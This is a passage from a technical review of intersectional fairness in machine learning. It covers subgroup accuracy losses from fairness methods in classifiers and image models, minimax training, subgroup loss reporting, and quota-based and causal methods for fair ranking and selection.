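Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum because gains for the less privileged subgroups came with losses for the most privileged. But the gains and losses do not cancel exactly. MirrorFair, which they regard as the leading method, raised the overall share of favourable decisions by an average of 6.4 points on these tasks.

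Favourable decisions can also be wrong. The least privileged subgroup's false-positive rate rose in 55 of the 84 combinations. In lending, some of the additional false positives would be people given loans they could not repay. The study did not compare accuracy by subgroup, so it shows which subgroups gained and lost favourable decisions but not which bore the accuracy loss.

Chen and colleagues then applied MirrorFair only to the two less privileged subgroups and left all other decisions unchanged. In nine of the 12 tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly from when MirrorFair was applied to everyone. The gap in positive rates was significantly larger than under full application in six tasks and smaller in one, and the overall share of favourable decisions rose by 8.1 percentage points instead of 6.4. A lender would have to make 1.7 more loans per 100 applicants to avoid taking any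 away from the more privileged subgroups.

### Losses for every group in image classifiers

Image classifiers show a less encouraging pattern. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested seven existing methods on CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute, and averaged the results over 13 labels such as "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat". The table compares two of the methods, each against its own ordinary network.

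| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, worse-served group | True-positive rate, better-served group | True-positive rate, worse-served group | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.5% | 90.1% | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 points |
| With fairness penalty | 91.1% | 87.9% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 points |
| Ordinary network, smaller | 92.7% | 91.4% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 8.0 points |
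| With Fair MixUp | 88.5% | 86.4% | 47.9% | 44.3% | 3.6 points |

The penalty closed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 points, but the network found far fewer of the positive cases in both groups. Missing these cases barely lowers accuracy because most of the labels are uncommon.

All seven methods lowered accuracy in the worse-served group, but two of them raised that group's true-positive rate, one by 9 points.

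Zietlow and colleagues attribute the losses to the size of the networks. A large network can label almost every training photograph correctly, so its training errors show hardly any gap between groups for a constraint to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs, and methods that ignore it during training may reduce it simply by making the network worse. Models of tabular data usually still make errors in training, 9% on average in the study by Chen and colleagues, so a method can shift those errors between groups. This may explain why the two studies found different patterns.

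Zietlow and colleagues made the training data more varied by repeatedly generating synthetic photographs for whichever group did worst on held-out data. With four groups, defined by gender and true label, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

### Training for the worst-off group

Minimax training aims to make the highest group error as low as possible, instead of making errors equal. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, do this with a game between a learner and a regulator:

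1. The regulator gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × the group's error), where η (eta) sets the step size. Groups with more errors therefore count for more in the next round.
4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3, and the output is an equal mixture of all the models.

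With K groups, the mixture comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-group error after ln K / (2ε²) rounds, if the learner always finds the best model. Here ε is a margin of error, not the ε of differential fairness. A margin of one percentage point takes about 13,900 rounds with 16 groups and 34,700 with 1,024, so adding subgroups lengthens training only moderately.

A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model with equal group errors. Suppose an equal-error model is wrong 35% of the time in every group. The minimax model minimizes the highest group error, so its error cannexceed 35% in any group. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, call this property "no unnecessary harm". A group can still have a higher error than it would under the unconstrained model.

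On COMPAS, with groups based on race and on sex, Diana and colleagues' minimax model had group error rates from 29.5% to about 32.5%. A model trained for equal errors was wrong 38% to 39% of the time in every group. The equality requirement probably does not explain the whole difference. Diana and colleagues point out that adding mistakes in a minimax model's better-served groups can make errors equal, which here would suggest an error rate of roughly 32.5% for every group. The equal-error algorithm apparently failed to find such a model. These figures come from the training data.

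Minimax training can still reduce average accuracy, as Group DRO, a method of this kind, did in the face-classification experiment by Aslam and colleagues. Pereira and colleagues let the developer choose the balance by minimising

(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × worst-group loss

With λ at 1, improving results for other groups does not lower the training objective once the worst-off group has reached its limit. A lower λ keeps some weight on everyone. Diana and colleagues instead let the developer set a maximum group error and then minimise the overall error subject to that maximum.

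A group whose outcomes are hard to predict can dominate minimax training. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 10% for group A and 30% for group B. One model has errors of 22% and 31%, and another has 14% and 33%. Minimax training selects the first, which has an error two points lower for group B but eight points higher for group A than the second. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest gap between a group's error and its lowest achievable error, selects the second. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) proposes a rule based on how far each group has moved from a fallback result towards its best one.

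When samples are small, a group may have the highest measured error only by chance. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that worst-group training can focus on noisy records instead of disadvantaged people, and that it does not reliably narrow the gaps between groups.

### What a subgroup loss report should contain

A single gap or average cannot show who gained and who lost. A useful report would give, for each subgroup and for broader groups such as all women:

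- the number of people and of positive cases in the test data
- accuracy, positive rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, before and after mitigation
- how many predictions changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right
- a confidence interval for each change, with a note on subgroups too small to judge
- any minimum rate that the developer set in advance, and whether the model meets it

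Where a group lost, the report should also identify who gained as a result, or explain why the loss is justified if nobody did.

Counting changed predictions gives a precise estimate because both models face the same people. If b people went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right among n people, then

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The table applies this to an invented test of 10,000 people, in which subgroup C is the 2% that loses 20 points.

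| Subgroup | People | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 150 | 160 | +0.2 ± 0.7 points |
| B | 4,800 | 140 | 130 | −0.2 ± 0.7 points |
| C | 200 | 50 | 10 | −20 ± 7 points |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 340 | 300 | −0.4 ± 0.5 points |

The overall change is small enough to be chance, but the loss in subgroup C is not.

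## Imposing intersectional fairness on rankings and selections

A classifier labels each person independently, but in a ranking or selection one person's result depends on everybody else's. A university with 100 places, for example, has to turn away the applicant ranked 101st, however good that person is. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, call this dependence the crucial difference between the two tasks. It also weakens the objection to levelling down, because a place that one person loses goes to someone else.

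### Measuring what a selection loses

The usual measure of utility is the total score of the people selected. If order matters, as when a recruiter reads a list from the top, researchers give more weight to the first positions:

discounted utility = Σ (score at position i) / log₂(i + 1)

The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.43. A ranking's normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is its discounted utility divided by that of the ranking in pure score order. An NDCG of 1 means that the ranking loses no utility.

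Suppose an employer has to choose four of these eight candidates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95, 80 | 88, 87 |
| Non-white | 90, 89 | 70, 60 |

| Rule | Scores chosen | Total | Loss | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 95, 90, 89, 88 | 362 | – | 1 |
| Two of each sex and two of each race | 90, 89, 88, 87 | 354 | 2.2% | 0.972 |
| One from each subgroup | 95, 90, 88, 70 | 343 | 5.2% | 0.965 |

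The second rule selects no white men and no non-white women, so it passes a check on each attribute while excluding two of the four subgroups. It also excludes the best candidate, a white man who scored 95. Because the rule requires two people of each sex and two of each race, it must select equal numbers of white men and non-white women. To select him, the employer would also have to select the non-white woman who scored 70. Their combined score is 165, less than the 176 of the non-white man and white woman they would replace.

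The intersectional rule loses more than twice as much total score as the single-attribute rule. The NDCG losses are much closer, at 3.5% for the intersectional rule and 2.8% for the single-attribute rule, because the woman who scored 70 takes the last position, which has the lowest weight. If the employer had to list her first, the NDCG for the same four people would be 0.909.

Percentage losses also depend on where the scale starts. Subtracting 60 from every score would not change who gets a place, but it would raise the two losses in total score from 2.2% and 5.2% to 6.6% and 15.6%. It is more informative to compare the losses with the advantage of choosing by score over a random draw. A random draw would give an average total of 329.5, and choosing by score alone adds 32.5 points. The rule for single attributes loses a quarter of this advantage, and the intersectional rule loses 58%.

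There is much less evidence on rankings than on classifiers. According to *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025), most methods for fair ranking handle attributes such as race and gender one at a time. The experiments described here date from 2019 to 2022. Each team chose its own constraint and measure of loss, so their results are hard to compare. The experiments do not cover recommendation systems or language models that rank people, and their figures may not apply to either.

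### Who is passed over within each group

Quotas on several attributes can lead a selector to pass over the best members of the groups the quotas are meant to help. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) gives the example of a committee of four that must have two men, two women and at least one white, one Black and one Asian member. The highest-scoring committee that meets these quotas has two white men (99 and 98), a Black woman (90) and an Asian woman (86), totalling 373. It leaves out two white women with 96 and 95 and two Black men with 91. Another committee, with a white man (99), a white woman (96), a Black man (91) and the same Asian woman, totals 372. It scores one point less but includes the best man, the best woman, the best white candidate and a top-scoring Black candidate.

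The first committee scores higher because a Black or Asian woman counts towards two quotas but takes up one place, which frees places for high scorers from groups that need no help. The selector has no such reason to pass over the best white men.

To limit this effect, Yang and colleagues measure how well a selection treats the best members of each group. Their simpler measure divides the lowest score accepted from a group by the highest score rejected from it. Their other measure compares the total score of the accepted members with the total for all members who scored at least as well. They write the selection as an integer program, with a variable for each person and position that is 1 if the person gets that position and 0 otherwise. The program maximises total score, subject to the quotas and a minimum level of treatment for each group. They raise the minimum for the worst-treated group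 as far as possible, then do the same for the next worst, and so on.

The experiments ranked 5,110 people from MEPS by how often they had used medical care, and 51 US computer science departments by publications. The quotas required roughly proportional numbers from each group at every point in the list. The groups were eight races and two age bands for the people, and two sizes and five regions for the departments.

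| Data | Places | Loss of total score from quotas | Further loss, first measure | Further loss, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 20 to 100 | 28% to 34% | 3% to 7% | 1% to 5% |
| Departments | 8 to 16 | 11% to 20% | 1% to 3% | 0% to 9% |

Balancing the treatment of groups therefore added much less to the loss than the quotas did. The quotas covered each attribute separately, so the experiment does not show how much intersectional quotas would have added to the loss.

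The losses on MEPS are large partly because a few people use far more care than everyone else. Replacing someone who had 300 medical visits with someone who had 60 greatly lowers the total, even though both are heavy users. A 30% loss on MEPS therefore can't be compared with a 30% loss in exam scores.

### University admissions with twelve subgroups

In *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues (2020) studied intersectional parity using one country's university admissions for 2017. They divided students into 12 subgroups by family income (three levels), type of school (private or public) and regional development (high or low). The average admission score was more than 60 points lower in the most disadvantaged subgroup than in the most privileged one, on a scale that goes up to 850.

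Their method chooses the students who maximise

total score − λ × Σ |subgroup's admission rate − overall admission rate|

The method selects the highest scorers when λ is zero and the same share of every subgroup when λ is very large. Each subgroup counts equally in the sum, whatever its size.

Mathioudakis and colleagues first imagined that all 75,000 students in the data had applied to a single programme. Nearly equalising the 12 subgroups' admission rates lowered the average score of admitted students by about 10 points when the programme took 5% of applicants, but by only 2.5 points when it took half. They explain that the subgroups differ most among the best scorers, so a more selective programme has to go further down the list to find enough students from disadvantaged subgroups.

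They then looked at eight real programmes, including four medical schools. Giving up one or two points of average score sharply reduced the disparities. They note that this loss can be worth less than one exam question and is unlikely to affect whether a student graduates.

Two features of the study make parity look easier than it would be in practice. The experiments cover only the 75,000 applicants who got a place somewhere, out of about 120,000. This excludes many low scorers, probably more of them from disadvantaged subgroups. In the medical schools, some of those subgroups had almost no applicants, a shortage that parity among applicants does not address, and the researchers ignored any subgroup with fewer than three.

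### Quotas at every position in a list

A list can contain the right number of people from a protected group but put them all at the bottom. FA\*IR, a re-ranking method, therefore counts the group's members up to each position in the list and compares that count with what a random draw would produce. It intervenes only if the shortfall is statistically significant. If a group should hold at least 30% of the positions, a random draw would leave it out of the first six positions 12% of the time and out of the first seven 8% of the time. At a significance level of 10%, the list must therefore include somebody from the group by position seven.

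Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, extended the method to several groups at once. It works as follows:

1. Sort the members of each group by score.
2. Calculate the combinations of minimum numbers that would pass the test at each position.
3. Fill the list from the top. If a group is short, take its best remaining member.
4. Otherwise, take the best remaining person from any group.

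When several combinations pass the test at the same position, the method picks the one a random draw would most likely produce, even if another would give a higher total score. Zehlike and colleagues chose this rule because they do not assume that scores mean the same thing in different groups. The losses they report are therefore not the smallest possible.

They also ran the older version of FA\*IR, which merges all protected people into one group. The table compares the NDCG loss from using one merged group with the loss from using separate subgroups. "Proportional" quotas match each subgroup's share of the data, while "equal" quotas reserve the same share of positions for each subgroup.

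| Data | Places | Proportional, merged | Proportional, separate | Equal, merged | Equal, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, three subgroups of people under 25 | 300 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.154 | 0.181 |
| German Credit, five subgroups by sex and age | 50 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| Law school test, three subgroups by sex and race | 300 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.021 |

With proportional quotas, protecting the subgroups separately reduced NDCG by less than 0.02 on all three datasets. Equal quotas reduced it far more on COMPAS and German Credit. On COMPAS, this was because the equal quota reserved a quarter of 300 places for young white women, who are 1.2% of the 6,173 people in the data, or about 74. Meeting the quota meant selecting most of them, almost regardless of score.

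Merging the groups usually reduced accuracy less because it helped some of them less. On the law school test, equal quotas for a merged group gave white women about four-fifths of the added visibility. With separate quotas, non-white women and non-white men gained about equally and white women lost a little. On German Credit, the proportional quota for a merged group changed nothing, because the original ranking already met it.

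A ranking's order can change a lot with only a small loss of NDCG. With proportional quotas on the law school test, NDCG fell by only 0.005, but the new order had almost no correlation with the old one, and one white man dropped 136 places. Many of the applicants near the top probably had the same or nearly the same score, so rearranging them barely changed NDCG. The change could still matter a great deal to an applicant who dropped below the cutoff for selection.

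### Adjusting the scores with a causal model

In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) adjust people's scores, whereas quotas change who gets a place without changing the scores. Their method estimates what each person's score would have been if everyone had belonged to the same subgroup, then ranks people by that estimate. The estimate comes from a causal model of how sex and race affect the score, directly or through other characteristics. The model includes a separate effect for combinations, such as being a Black woman.

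The user has to decide which characteristics are a fair basis for differences. For example, a removal company might hire people partly for their ability to lift weights. If the company regards lifting ability as a legitimate requirement, the adjustment leaves that ability unchanged and removes only the direct effects of sex and race, so men will still get more than their share of the jobs. If the company does not, the adjustment also removes the average difference in lifting ability between the sexes.

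On three versions of this invented dataset, the adjusted rankings lost between 1% and 10% of the total original score. In the basic version, the loss was 3% to 4%, compared with at most 1% for a quota on race alone. On 15,675 people from MEPS, the rankings lost 13.6% to 18.8%, a loss that Yang and colleagues attribute to the uneven spread of the scores.

For a ranking of 4,162 COMPAS records meant to put the lowest-risk defendants first, the paper reports a loss of 3% to 10% in one passage and at most 4% in another. The larger range covers both ways of treating previous arrests, as a fair basis for ranking or as a product of discrimination. When the model treated arrests as a product of discrimination, the first 500 people on the list were all Black. Causal adjustment can therefore reverse a disparity instead of removing it.

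They also trained a ranking model on adjusted scores for the removal company. Its average precision, which measures how well the top of its list matches the correct one, was 77% without adjustment. After training on scores adjusted for everything, including lifting ability, it was 27% on ordinary test data and 91% on adjusted test data. Adjusting the test data also changed its scores, which probably gave the model a different and easier list to match, so the 91% does not mean that fairness improved the model.

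Adjusting scores applies a different correction to each subgroup, which may be illegal for the same reason as separate thresholds. One alternative is to score everyone with the same formula but choose one that gives a fairer result, for example by giving less weight to one exam and more to another. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) studies how to find such a formula for several protected groups while staying close to the original one. Cai disputes earlier suggestions that the number of groups has little effect on computing time.

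### Merging several rankings into one

An admissions committee may need to merge its members' rankings of candidates into a single list. A standard approach, the Kemeny method, finds the list that contradicts the fewest of the members' preferences between pairs of candidates. Black women will also rank low in the merged list if most members rank them low.

*MANI-Rank* (Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison, 2022) adds fairness constraints to this method. For each group, it calculates how often a member ranks above a non-member, across all such pairs. A group that scores 50% does neither better nor worse than everyone else. The constraints limit the gap between the highest and lowest scores, both for each attribute and for the intersectional subgroups. The loss is the additional share of the committee's pairwise preferences that the fair ranking contradicts.

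They generated sets of 150 rankings of 90 candidates and set the limit at 10 percentage points. The candidates covered three genders and five races, with six people in each of the 15 subgroups. Constraining gender and race but not the subgroups left a gap between subgroups well above the limit, as in the blue and green example. Constraining only the subgroups left the gender gap above 10 points. This is more surprising, because a gap in positive rates on one attribute cannot exceed the largest gap between subgroups.

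The difference arises because a pair of women of different races counts towards the subgroup figures but not towards the gender figure, which compares women only with people of other genders. Leaving out those pairs makes the gap larger. If every subgroup of women did 10 points better than every subgroup of men in this dataset, the gap between women and men would be 14 points. A developer who uses pairwise measures therefore has to constrain the single attributes as well.

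The loss was largest when the members closely agreed on an unequal order. When they disagreed, their biases partly cancelled out, so the constraint had less to correct. Tightening the limit raised the loss steadily.

Cachel and colleagues also merged rankings of 200 students by their scores in maths, reading and writing. The constraints reduced the gap between subgroups defined by gender, race and subsidised lunches from 52 points to 5. They do not report how much further the fair list departed from the three exam rankings than a list merged without the constraints.

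### When a quota raises true quality

All these losses are calculated as if the scores were correct. If the scores understate some people's ability, a quota can improve the selection, just as a fair classifier can be more accurate when judged against the true outcomes than against biased labels. In the example with four places, the intersectional rule replaces a non-white man who scored 89 with a non-white woman who scored 70. If non-white women's scores are more than 19 points too low and the other scores are correct, the rule selects a more able group than the scores alone would. The rule for single attributes selects no non-white woman, so it would still lose eight points.

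Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, analyse this argument mathematically. In their main model, each person has a true value, and the selector sees that value multiplied by a factor of 1 or less for each disadvantaged group the person belongs to. If the factor is 0.9 for women and 0.8 for non-white people, a non-white woman's apparent value is 72% of her true value. They measure the true value of the people selected as a share of the highest possible.

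They proved that quotas on single attributes generally cannot bring this share to 100%, even in a very large pool of candidates. Quotas for each subgroup, set close to its proportion of the pool, can bring the share as near to 100% as desired. The selector does not need to know how strong the bias is.

The extreme case shows why. Suppose 400 candidates, 100 from each of four subgroups, compete for 200 places. Their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every subgroup. The bias is so strong that the selector ranks every white man above everyone else, and every non-white man and white woman above every non-white woman.

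| Quota | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women | Share of best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 83% |
| At least 100 women and 100 non-white people | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 67% |
| At least 67 women and 67 non-white people | 100 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 89% |
| 50 from each subgroup | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

With the second quota, the selector takes all 100 white men and then needs 100 people who count towards both requirements. This leaves no places for even the best white women and non-white men, and the result is worse than with no quota. The third row shows the best result that quotas on single attributes can achieve here, which matches the limit of 8/9 that Mehrotra and colleagues derived.

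With milder bias, the advantage of intersectional quotas nearly disappears. If each disadvantage halves a person's apparent value, the same model gives 92.2% with no quota and 99.6% when half the places are reserved for women and half for non-white people. If each disadvantage lowers apparent value by a fifth, the results are 99.2% and more than 99.9%. On quality alone, the case for quotas is therefore much stronger than the case for making them intersectional, unless the bias is severe or falls mainly on one combination of attributes.

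How well quotas on single attributes work also depends on the form of the bias. If each disadvantage lowers the scores of the people who have it by a fixed number of points, and a person with two disadvantages loses the sum, these quotas can recover almost all of the true value. Similarly, in the earlier result for base rates, intersectional parity added little to the loss if the effects of sex and race were additive.

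### Testing the assumption about bias

The main assumptions of the theorem about intersectional quotas are that true values have the same distribution in every subgroup and that bias does not change the order of people within a subgroup.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. In the admissions data, the most disadvantaged students scored over 60 points lower on average than the most privileged. If the exams understate their ability by that much, equal admission rates could improve the intake. If the exams measure preparation for university correctly, equal admission rates lower the average score of admitted students by up to 10 points, even if unequal schooling caused the gap. Both cases would produce the same scores, so the scores cannot confirm the assumption.

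Mehrotra and colleagues cite a study of Swedish research fellowships as evidence of intersectional bias. Women with no connection to the review committee received lower scores than women with a connection or men without one. This finding supports correcting the scores in those reviews, but it does not show that the average true value is equal across subgroups in other settings.

Later performance is better evidence of whether an admission test understates a group's ability. Mathioudakis and colleagues mention research on US law schools in which applicants of colour had much lower admission test scores but performed comparably to white students once admitted. This suggests that the test understated their ability. But the research covers only admitted students, and the schools may have picked applicants of colour who had strengths that the test missed.

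A selector can make a closer comparison among those who only just got a place. Suppose non-white women admitted with scores around 70 later do as well as men admitted with scores around 89. The score then understates these women's performance by about 19 points, and the quota causes no real loss. If the women do clearly worse than those men, at least part of the measured loss is real. With only a few such people a year, it could take many years to tell which is the case.

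The second assumption fails if bias affects some members of a subgroup more than others. For example, reviewers might mark down only the non-white women whose names sound foreign to them. An intersectional quota would then select the wrong women, because the highest scorers in the subgroup would no longer be the best candidates. The quota would still raise the number of non-white women selected but recover less of the lost value.

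### When group membership is uncertain

All of these methods require data on who belongs to which subgroup. Some candidates do not answer questions about race or disability, and some organisations guess the answers from names or photographs. Intersectional labels are more error-prone than labels for a single attribute because every attribute has to be right. If guesses about sex and race are each right 90% of the time and the errors are unrelated, both are right for only 81% of people.

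Selecting by score makes these errors worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are non-white women. A program correctly labels 80 of them but gives the same label to 45 of the other 900 applicants, so 64% of its labels for this subgroup are right. An employer reserves ten places for the highest scorers with that label. If the 45 tend to have higher scores, they could easily take seven of the ten places. The employer would have met its quota according to the labels, but only three places would have gone to non-white women.

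The measured loss would also be smaller because the reserved places went to people with higher scores, so a low reported loss can be a sign of bad labels.

One remedy is to count probabilities instead of labels. Someone with a 60% chance of belonging to the subgroup would count as 0.6 of a person towards the quota, and the employer would keep selecting until the sum reached ten. This works only if the probabilities are accurate among high scorers, not just on average. In the example, the average is 64%, but the true figure among the ten people selected is 30%. The employer could check the probabilities by asking a sample of those selected to state their race and sex voluntarily.

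The choice of groups can also be uncertain. Thonet and Renders (2020), in *Multi-Grouping Robust Fair Ranking*, question the usual practice of dividing the population in one fixed way. A list that is fair by sex and race may be unfair by age and disability, so a selector who does not know which groups an auditor will compare has to allow for several groupings.
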